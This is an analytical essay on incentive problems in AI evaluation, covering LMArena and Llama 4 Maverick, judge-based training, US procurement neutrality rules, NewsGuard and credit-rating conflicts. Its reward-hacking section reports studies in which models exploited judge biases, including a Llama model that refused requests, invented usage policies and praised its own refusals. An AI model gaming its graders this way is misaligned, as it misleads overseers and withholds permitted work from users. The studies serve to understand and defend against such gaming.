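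Arena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help labs find their best version. If voters like some variants more than others, the winner will keep its advantage no matter how many new votes arrive. The real disagreement is over whether that advantage counts as improvement. Arena says it does, because it aims to measure what people prefer. The Decoder quotes it as saying that if tests before release help models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". But the same gain may be worthless to someone who uses the ranking as a guide to accuracy or balance.

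Arena said the scores of the two identical copies did not really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but it does not address the objection to publishing only the higher score.

Arena also denied favouring large labs. It said that any developer could enter as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. These figures weaken the charge that Arena favoured those two labs, but they do not explain why Meta had 43. Arena rejected the claim that its policy was unstated, pointing to rules on unreleased models that it had published in March 2024. But it promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that labs may test several variants, so a small lab reading the old rules could easily have missed this.

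The dispute over open models' share of votes is mostly about which models count as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave its own figure of 40.9% for open models. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones, and their two figures add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's. Arena acknowledged that it shows the best models more often and said it does so because users prefer them.

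Finally, Arena pointed out that the training experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed test scored by an AI judge instead of human voters. The researchers had already noted that Arena-Hard rankings correlate closely with Arena's own, at 98.6%. But that figure is for models that nobody had trained specifically for the test. A model trained on Arena data might please an AI judge more than it pleases people, so the experiment cannot show how many rating points the data would add on Arena itself.

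### The rules in 2026

Arena had promised to label a lab's score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in if the lab had tested more than ten models at once. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy in force in October 2026, applies a "preliminary" label to every model tested privately before release, however many the lab tested. It doesn't specify how many fresh votes are needed to remove the label or whether Arena discards the votes from private testing.

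The policy still lets labs test several variants and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal, although it now keeps a public list of the models it has retired. It could remove most of the selection bias by stating how many variants a lab tested and basing the public score only on votes cast after release. This would not expose labs' unreleased work.

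Arena has tightened its rules against listing one version of a model and releasing another. A lab that launches a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the Arena and release versions are identical, release the model within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard.

The April 2026 version of Arena's policy let developers choose the system prompt for a public model. A lab could have used this to give its model a style that voters like. The October version no longer includes that permission.

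Labs still receive data. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* capped their share at 20% of the votes, but the current policy states no limit and says that Arena shares conversations with labs "to help them improve their models".

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. In its launch announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Meta advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". That score put the model second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Meta let people download a different version. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta said in its documentation that it had optimised the version on LMArena "for conversationality".

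Two days after the release, LMArena said in a statement that Willison quotes that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change its rules. Meta said it experiments with all kinds of custom variants. The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules.

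By April 12, the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The drop of 30 places somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two versions, because many models had similar scores. Other evaluators found the released model respectable. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the model 15th of the 101 that the research group tracked at the time, using an index that combines many benchmarks. But developers who chose Maverick for its second place could not get the version that had earned it. Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me".

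Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its work on generative AI, flatly denied. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms to start a rival company, but his account fits what Meta had already disclosed about LMArena. Using a different variant for each test is another way to select the best scores, because a lab could use one variant that excels at conversation and another that excels at mathematics, then publish results that no single model can achieve.

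### Length, formatting and flattery

In the published comparisons, the experimental Maverick wrote longer answers than other models, with more formatting and many emojis. Voters cannot easily check a long answer, so they may take its length as a sign of effort and its headings as a sign of clear thinking. In Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a reporter who read the comparisons was baffled that voters kept preferring wordy answers that were often wrong. A reader of the blogger Zvi joked that models win on LMArena by praising the user first, and that it was hard to find a Maverick answer that didn't start this way. These are two people's impressions, but LMArena described the model as customised to suit human preferences.

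Arena's adjustment for length and formatting is called style control. In a version that adjusts only for length,

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + g × (extra length of A's answer)

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses. The software estimates g from all the votes, including those in which a usually brief model happened to write a long answer. Suppose it finds that, between equally strong models, an answer twice as long as its rival wins 60% of the time. A model that always writes twice as much as an equally good rival would get a rating about 70 points higher without style control, and the same rating with it.

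Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, moved the experimental Maverick from second place to fifth. The released version ranked 32nd, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the difference. The two versions may also have differed in substance, and the experimental one may have used a friendly tone or praise, which style control doesn't adjust for.

Adjusting for style can also take away credit that a model deserves. A complete list of the voter IDs Ohio accepts is longer than a partial list, and better. If Arena's voters choose the longer answer, the calculation can't separate the effect of its length from the effect of the information in it. Labs can also adapt by training their models to use a style that the formula doesn't yet include. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which has recorded changes of method since July 2025, at least lets outsiders see when the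 formula changes.

### Training against an AI judge

A lab can learn what human voters like only as fast as they vote, whereas an AI judge can grade thousands of answers an hour. This makes the judge useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and the training makes the better-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The lab repeats this for hundreds of rounds. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum:

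judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The grader's bias includes a preference for long answers, flattery and answers that say they are good. Noise averages out over many rounds, but training can raise the score either by improving the answers or by exploiting the bias. Once the easy improvements in quality run out, exploiting the bias may be easier.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports this change in small models trained to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers every 20 rounds without influencing the training. On a medical test, the two judges' scores rose together for about 240 rounds. Claude's score then peaked at 31% and fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On the science test, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Stricter grading alone could explain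 why Claude's scores were lower, but not why they fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

The researchers partly remedied this by randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria in each round, which made it harder for the model to gain from one trick. The science score still fell, but by 16 to 18 points. An evaluator that offers its judge for training could do the same, although customers might object to paying for a judge whose standard keeps changing.

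A better judge helps more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak judge with a strong one. On medical answers, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models 83% of the time and the strong one 92%. At regular intervals during training, the team checked how many of the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied were rejected by all three panel models. The share of these false credits rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

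The judge gave false credit to answers that did only one of two things a criterion required, hinted at a point without making it, or merely discussed the right general topic. All three errors could plausibly occur in grading political balance. If a criterion requires "the strongest case for voter ID and evidence on how often fraud occurs", a model might learn to make only a general remark about fraud.

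Forum AI's judges agreed with its experts 86% of the time, a rate between those of the weak and strong judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. The comparison is loose, because they measured agreement with other AI models on single medical criteria. But it suggests that a judge with a respectable agreement rate could still be easy to exploit.

Even a judge that applies the criteria correctly can give misleading scores if the criteria are incomplete. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel the rubric, the panel preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original on 86% of medical questions, but without the rubric it preferred the original on 78%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. Experts can list what a good answer should contain more easily than every way it could go wrong. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded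 answers for including something, and only about 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults.

Both teams were mostly from Scale AI, which would sell more expert data if labs decided that cheap rubrics weren't good enough. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a team at Meta and Yale, found a more extreme case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained a small Llama model against a judge that reasons before it gives a score. The model learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then declare the refusal appropriate. Judges scored these responses highly, though a person who had asked for a story would have seen the problem immediately. On the creative writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and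 ranked above much stronger models.

These experiments used small models and often cheap judges. A leading lab would use better judges, combine several sources of feedback and have people read samples of the answers. It would probably notice if a chatbot refused to write stories, but it might not notice if one had learned to add an empty sentence about the other side to every political answer.

### Renting the judge and buying the answers

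A lab could rent Forum AI's judge for training and later appear in one of the company's rankings. There is no public evidence that a lab has done this, but the incentive is plain, since the lab would be training its model with the same judge that later grades it. The lab would not need the ranking's secret questions, because it could use its own questions to learn which answers the judge scores highly.

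On the optimistic reading, training a model to satisfy a judge is how evaluation ought to work, because if the judge captures what thoughtful experts consider fair, the model will learn to treat users more fairly. The experiments offer evidence for this reading. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the independent judge's scores also rose for the first 240 rounds. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong judge, the model's results on a separate medical test, with criteria written by doctors, kept improving until training ended.

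The score may instead have improved because the test no longer measures what it used to. Suppose 25% of a chatbot's political answers are unbalanced and the judge catches 86% of them, so it reports 21.5% as unbalanced, leaving aside good answers that it wrongly fails. The lab then trains the chatbot against the judge. The chatbot still gives unbalanced answers 25% of the time, but now mostly of the kind the judge misses. The judge catches only 40% of them, so the reported rate falls to 10%. The evaluator could still truthfully quote its old agreement figure, because it measured that figure on answers written before the training.

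Agreement figures can mislead even before a lab starts to exploit them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. In the same project, an automated system for improving prompts found keywords that the judge favoured and began adding boilerplate full of them to every explanation, which raised the score without adding any substance.

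Buying training examples from the evaluator raises a slightly different problem, because the evaluator chooses which weaknesses to fix. Suppose it tests 20 topics, finds five on which the chatbot scores 45, and sells the lab expert answers that raise those five to 85. The average score on the test rises by 10 points. If users ask about 200 topics and the other 195 have not changed, the average quality of the answers they see rises by only 1 point. The lab may get a much larger benefit if the chatbot learns something general from the examples, such as how to present an argument it seems to reject. The evaluator can't use its test to distinguish these cases unless the test includes topics for which it sold no data.

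An evaluator can reduce these risks by using one judge for its public rankings and renting out a different one, and by having experts regrade some of each new model's answers. It can also try to exploit its own judge before a lab does. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) shows how to screen judges for flaws that a model would exploit in training, and acknowledges that the same knowledge could help someone game an evaluation.

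### What another evaluator's test would show

A held-out test by a second evaluator could help decide between the two readings. The second evaluator would need its own secret questions, its own experts and a judge from a different company, and it should not have sold the lab any data. It would grade the chatbot's versions from before and after the training without knowing which was which. Suppose the first evaluator's score had risen from 75 to 95. If the second evaluator's score rose by 15 points, most of the improvement would probably be real. If it did not rise, the lab had probably trained the chatbot to suit the first evaluator's test. If it fell, the training had made the chatbot worse by the second evaluator's standard, as happened late in the medical and science experiments.

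The test would have to be fairly large. If each version answered its own 500 questions and scored around 80%, luck would typically move the difference between the two scores by about 2.5 points. Giving both versions the same questions would usually reduce this effect.

A different AI judge is not enough on its own. The Llama model that invented usage policies also fooled judges that were not used to train it, including GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues had based the training judge on the preferences of another OpenAI model, so that judge and GPT-4.1 may have shared a weakness. People should therefore read some of the answers and judge them as a whole as well as against a rubric, since the rubric may have left out what went wrong.

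For a subjective quality such as balance, a flat result on the second test would still be ambiguous. If the two evaluators' definitions differed as much as Forum AI's and Anthropic's do, the chatbot might have become more balanced by only the first evaluator's definition. To tell gaming from a difference in definition, the first evaluator's experts could also grade answers to new questions by hand, without their AI judge. If they saw an improvement, the two evaluators probably disagreed about what balance means. If they did not, the chatbot had either learned to score well with the AI judge or improved only on the questions it had practised.

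## Governments as buyers and as a source of pressure

Labs also want good grades for balance because the US government requires the AI it buys to be politically neutral. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". That December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, told agencies how to apply it. Companies that sell chatbots to the government now need evidence that the chatbots are neutral, and some may pay an evaluator for it.

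### The December 2025 memo

OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), covers any language model that an agency buys, though it only encourages compliance for national security systems. The first of its two principles, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Graders can check much of this against an answer key.

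The second principle, ideological neutrality, has two parts. Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The second part concerns the developer's intentions, but a bias test measures the model's answers, so a model that picked up a slant from its training data could fail the test even though nobody intended it. A developer that openly published a partisan system prompt might satisfy the second part, though perhaps not the first. A grade for balance is therefore only indirect evidence of compliance, but agencies can obtain it much more easily than evidence of intent.

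Every vendor must provide an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report answers that violate the principles, and a model card or similar document. A model card summarises how the developer trained and tested a model and what risks it found. None of these has to include a bias score. An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, can also ask for system prompts, details of content filters and the results of bias tests "conducted by the vendor". The memo's example is a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics, the approach Anthropic had published a month earlier.

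The memo directs agencies to make these requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This gives vendors a reason to find biased answers before an agency does. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. An evaluator whose revenue depended on the memo would want an extension even if the rules had not made chatbots fairer.

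### Vendors that test themselves

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate their own models. She points out that OMB's general memo on buying AI, from April 2025, requires independent evaluation, but that M-26-04 doesn't mention it. Vendors can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and she argues that the government "cannot outsource its testing and evaluation to the very parties who benefit". She also objects that M-26-04 sets no minimum level of detail for vendors' documents and lets users' complaints go to the vendor instead of the government.

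The missing requirement may matter less than she suggests, because Vought describes the new memo as a complement to the April one, and agencies should apply both. But a busy purchasing officer will probably work from the newer list, under which vendors provide their own results.

Hickok also criticises the treatment of existing contracts, which agencies must change only "to the extent practicable" or when extending them. Most leading labs already had contracts, some of them nearly free. xAI agreed in September 2025 to provide Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, and OpenAI charged $1. An outside evaluation would cost far more than such a contract brings in, so a lab would buy one only to protect its position in government or its wider reputation. Companies that build products on labs' models are more likely to buy evaluations, because they may charge the government ordinary prices and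 have to vouch for a model they did not train.

Demand for evidence also depends on enforcement, because contractors have little reason to pay for proof that their models are balanced if agencies rarely penalize them for biased ones. Hickok's group and others warned OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its conspiratorial claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Hickok says the administration still kept expanding its use of Grok.

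### How agencies applied the rules in 2026

The Energy Department told its purchasing staff in May that vendors' documents should support "independent testing". But the contract clause in its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires the contractor itself to test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, to check every year that the system still complies, and to provide a summary if the department asks.

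The department's definition of neutrality is stricter than OMB's. Unless a user requests a particular perspective, answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whatever the developer intended. Read literally, this is impossible, because even an accurate statement that voter impersonation is rare disadvantages the view that it is common. Contractors might therefore pay an outside evaluator to define a reasonable level of compliance and certify that they meet it. The yearly check could also bring evaluators repeat business, though the clause does not yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

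By contrast, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, dropped most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording from earlier drafts of its AI clause, including a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The final clause, effective October 19, requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts, though the model must still acknowledge uncertainty.

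Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman said the changes to GSA's AI acquisitions clause reflect how unworkable the old requirement was (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Part of that requirement survives, because GSA can still ask contractors for documents and testing methods tied to the principles that the clause no longer lists.

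The government also reserves the right to run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. It can suspend a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

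The GSA clause could raise or lower demand for outside evaluators. A contractor may be able to show reasonable efforts with its own records, and the government's tests could make a private grade redundant. But an agency that wants automated assessments needs an AI judge, and it could rent one from an evaluator. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any model change that materially increases bias. Such an increase is hard to measure. A contractor would have to grade about 6,500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in biased answers from 20% to 22%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Few human panels could do this after every update, so the rule favours companies that sell AI judges.

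The Pentagon issued its guidance on October 20, the day after the GSA clause took effect. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the guidance makes compliance with the White House's principles mandatory. It gives staff three templates, for choosing what a vendor must disclose, requesting bids and writing the contract. Staff can adapt them to the risk of each purchase. The guidance also suggests making vendors' documents a formal part of their bids. A good outside grade could therefore help a company win a Pentagon contract as well as keep one.

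OMB and the Energy Department do not require contractors to hire an outside evaluator, and neither do the GSA and Pentagon rules, as reported. The rules created demand for evidence of neutrality, but outside evaluators have to compete with contractors' own staff, and possibly with the government, to supply it.

### Whose definition of neutrality counts

A contractor that buys a grade wants an agency to accept it, so evaluators have a reason to adopt the agency's definition of neutrality. That definition can be political. Trump's order gave diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma, though Vought's memo left the example out.

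Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot 200 questions, 20 of them about race and gender. The chatbot passes 184, including all 20, for a score of 92%. The agency regards any mention of discrimination as ideological and would fail the chatbot on those 20, lowering its score to 82%. If the agency requires 90%, the evaluator's grade is useless to the contractor. A rival evaluator that graded those 20 questions as the agency does would have a more useful product. If a later administration considered it biased to leave out discrimination, evaluators would have a reason to change those criteria again.

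A government is entitled to decide what it buys, and an evaluator can honestly report whether a chatbot meets the government's rules. The evaluator misleads the public only if it presents the result as a general measure of balance. But a contractor would like to advertise its grade as a general measure, and an evaluator would save money by using one rubric to test both compliance and balance.

### Forum AI's claim to independence

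Forum AI argues that evaluators should be independent of both labs and the government. It says labs have commercial and ideological biases and lack expertise in disputed political questions. The company accepts that the government can set ground rules and calls OMB's "a reasonable start". But it says officials should not judge individual answers, because that would lead to the state control of information that the First Amendment exists to prevent. It also warns against using bias evaluation for "punishing companies whose politics you don't like".

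Forum AI made this argument in early March 2026. The administration had just cut Anthropic out of federal contracts in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared that military AI "will not be woke". The argument was also good marketing, because agencies had until March 11 to update their purchasing policies and, as Forum AI pointed out, had no established method for evaluating bias.

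Forum AI's work for government contractors gives officials indirect influence over what it can sell, because the contractors are paying for proof that officials will accept. This doesn't directly contradict the company's claim to independence, since contractors are not the government. There is no public information on how much Forum AI earns from contractors or whether it grades their chatbots by the criteria it uses in NewsBench.

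NewsBench is the best evidence that Forum AI does not tailor its grades to the administration. It graded Grok harshly, even though the administration had been expanding Grok's use. The evidence is limited, because NewsBench also found left-leaning failures in the other three chatbots, which supported the administration's main complaint about AI.

### NewsGuard's ratings and its AI business

NewsGuard has already clashed with officials who reject its definition of good journalism. The journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of The Wall Street Journal, founded it in 2018 to rate news sources. Its staff score each source out of 100 using nine weighted criteria, such as whether it repeatedly publishes false information, corrects its errors and discloses its owners. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company has rated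 38,742 sources. Publishers can comment on a rating before it appears, but the paying customers are readers and advertisers who want to avoid unreliable sites, so NewsGuard avoids the usual problem of depending on the companies it rates.

NewsGuard (2025) announced a service that gives AI companies data on false claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence operations, lists of the websites that spread them, and stress tests of their models. A week earlier, the company had published an audit in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a pro-Russian network 33% of the time. Like Forum AI, NewsGuard sells a remedy for failures it finds in its own tests.

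In June 2026, NewsGuard launched NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that costs $6 a month and answers only from 12,000 sources that the company rates as reliable. Publishers get half of the revenue when the chatbot cites them. NewsGuard (2026) promoted the chatbot with its own finding that 11 leading AI models spread false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time. The company now competes with chatbots that it tests, so bad results for them help it sell its own. It has also become less independent of publishers, because some now help to market the chatbot and a good rating can earn a publisher money.

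### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused NewsGuard in November 2024 of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative media. Trump made him chairman two months later. In May 2025, the FTC, which enforces competition law, ordered NewsGuard to hand over documents going back to its founding and to identify its customers. NewsGuard says that it provided more than 40,000 pages and that its legal costs approached 30% of its revenue from services for advertisers.

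That September, the FTC approved a merger between two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, with conditions. The first draft of its order covered advertising decisions based on political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster to which NewsGuard had given a low rating, complained that the draft would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard. The final order also covered services that judge the truthfulness of news or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". NewsGuard says a long-standing client then declined to renew its contract. In February 2026, the company sued the FTC, alleging that the commission was punishing it for speech protected by the First Amendment.

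The FTC denies this. It told the court that it was investigating collusion in advertising and that NewsGuard had mischaracterised Ferguson's remarks, according to *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026). In April 2026, the FTC and eight states accused three other advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding since 2018 on a common standard for the websites where they would place ads. The FTC alleged that firms like NewsGuard had used the "misinformation" label to promote defunding disfavoured political views. The three groups agreed to orders that bar them from using such criteria unless an advertiser asks for them.

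The FTC's concern about competition would be reasonable even if NewsGuard's ratings were fair. If every large agency followed the same list, a publisher that one rater had misjudged could lose much of its advertising at once. NewsGuard replies that it has less than 0.1% of the market for tools that help advertisers avoid harmful sites. If so, it could hardly have controlled that market, although agencies could still have colluded without it.

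NewsGuard also denies political bias, pointing out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC and the conservative Daily Caller scores higher than the liberal Daily Kos. These examples show that it does not simply mark down conservative outlets, but they cannot rule out a smaller bias on average, because NewsGuard chose the pairs and its critics might dispute which outlets deserve similar scores. Chatbot evaluators would have the same difficulty defending themselves.

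The courts have not settled whether the FTC retaliated. At a hearing in March 2026, Judge Dabney Friedrich called the FTC's demands "exceedingly broad", according to Law360's *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission et al* (2026). The FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard in April, saying the settlements with the advertising groups had resolved the matter. NewsGuard responded that the settlements made things worse by extending the Omnicom restrictions to more agencies. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that Friedrich then refused a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but allowed the company to ask again.

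NewsGuard appealed. By early October 2026, appeals judges had questioned its lawyer about the harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeal appears to be undecided. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that received a similar demand, won an injunction and then a settlement in which the FTC promised not to issue a comparable demand, according to Mondaq's *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit Media Matters For America*.

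The case shows that officials can hurt an evaluator without buying from it or regulating it directly, whatever the courts decide about the FTC's motives. Omnicom needed approval for a merger, so the FTC could set conditions on which ratings Omnicom used. Labs and contractors that sell to the government are similarly exposed because an agency can suspend their models or decline to renew their contracts. They may avoid an evaluator that officials dislike even if nobody tells them to. NewsGuard can still sell to readers and to customers in other countries, but a startup that mostly served federal contractors would find it much harder to keep a definition of balance that the administration rejected.

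## Lessons from credit and sustainability ratings

Credit rating agencies have sold grades to the companies they grade for about half a century, long enough for researchers to measure how this has affected the grades. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The scale runs from AAA, for the safest debt, down to D, for debt already in default. Each small step, such as from A− to A, is called a notch. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the market.

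### Why borrowers began to pay

Investors originally paid for credit ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds, in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, anyone could read the ratings for free. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) points to cheap photocopying as the reason for the change, because it let one subscriber pass the ratings on to everyone else. Rankings from Arena and Forum AI can be passed on just as easily, which is one reason both companies look to labs for income.

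Issuers were willing to pay for ratings because a good one lowers the interest they owe. In 2008, S&P charged most corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the amount they borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500. A $500 million bond could therefore earn S&P as much as $212,500.

Regulation gave issuers a second reason to pay for ratings. American rules restricted some insurers and savings institutions to debt rated BBB− or better, known as investment grade, and let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. Only ratings from agencies recognised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) counted. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that the agencies were really selling "regulatory licenses". An insurer bound by these rules could not buy a bond without an investment-grade rating from a recognised agency, even if its own analysts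 considered the bond safe. The issuer would have to pay for that rating even if it gave investors no new information, so an agency could stay profitable without being accurate.

If Partnoy is right, changing who pays would solve only part of the problem. Lucas (2023) makes a similar point in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*. He accepts that issuers shop for high ratings, but denies that ending issuer payment would by itself make ratings accurate.

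### When S&P changed who paid

Between 1970 and 1974, Moody's charged issuers for ratings while S&P still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. S&P rated the bonds lower than Moody's did until it also began charging issuers, and then the difference disappeared. The switch is the most likely cause, because a change in the economy would probably have affected both agencies' ratings.

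S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This pattern is hard to explain if S&P had simply decided that it had been too strict.

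But S&P's ratings only rose to the level of Moody's, and the rise alone doesn't show which level was right. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) checked ratings against later defaults and found that agencies became relatively better at predicting them after they started charging issuers. The higher ratings may therefore have reflected better information. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies consider a company's private information only if the company pays, so S&P may have learned that some bonds were safer than they looked. Both explanations could be partly true. An AI evaluator can make the same case for working with labs, because a lab can show a paying partner things it would not show a critic.

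Evidence from an agency that investors pay is less favourable to the issuer-pays model. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's ratings with those of Rapid Ratings, which is funded by subscriptions. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to identify companies at risk of default, even after the study adjusted for Moody's practice of avoiding frequent changes. Rapid Ratings also ranked companies by risk more accurately. The two firms use different methods, so who pays may not explain the whole difference.

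Investors can bias a rating too, because someone who already owns a bond does not want it downgraded. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings favoured their client's position, though less so when the company had more sophisticated investors to scrutinise the result. Selling to businesses would not remove every pressure on an AI evaluator either, since a bank that had built its customer service on one chatbot might resent a bad grade for it.

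The most recent evidence comes from loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. In 2005, the Walt Disney Company arranged to borrow up to $2.25 billion on such terms. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, used such differences in cost to test whether agencies hesitate to downgrade clients when doing so would hurt them. In a typical quarter, an agency downgraded about 2.6% of borrowers. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the rate was about 1.9%.

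Herpfer and Maturana considered several innocent explanations, such as borrowers hiding bad news. They found the same reluctance after commodity prices collapsed, when everybody could see that certain companies were in trouble. It was strongest for the clients likely to be most profitable for the agency. No single test is conclusive, but an innocent explanation would have to account for all the results.

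The study also found that when the agencies had more reason to be lenient, the banks that made the loans raised their margin over the benchmark interest rate by about 6% of the average margin. They were also more likely to sell those loans to other investors, such as mutual funds, which mostly did not demand the extra interest. Biased grades therefore did the least harm to those who knew how the agencies worked. Similarly, AI labs can use their own test results to discount a generous public grade, but most people choosing a chatbot can't.

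### Where the agencies had the most discretion

These effects are modest because corporate bonds are fairly easy to rate. Companies publish accounts, and analysts have decades of defaults to learn from. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) were much harder to rate. A CDO pools loans or other debts and divides the income into slices called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first, so the top tranche can earn an AAA rating even if many of the underlying debts are risky. Investors accept the lowest interest on the AAA tranche, so the bank arranging the deal wants it to be as large as possible.

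Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and compared what one leading agency's model implied with what the agency approved. The agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its model did. In a 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang report that 84% of the adjustments were upward and that the adjustments added an average of 12.1% of the deal to the AAA tranche. On a $500 million CDO, that would be about $60 million of extra AAA debt.

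The agency made the largest upward adjustments to the CDOs that looked worst in the model. In the fifth of deals with the smallest AAA share under the model, that share was 42.6%, but the agency allowed 69.4%. In the top fifth, it made almost no adjustment. Features that might have justified extra credit, such as insurance or an experienced manager, did not explain the pattern, and the CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The agency also applied a looser standard than it advertised. About 91% of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met only its AA standard for default risk. After correcting for both problems, the average AAA tranche should have been rated BBB.

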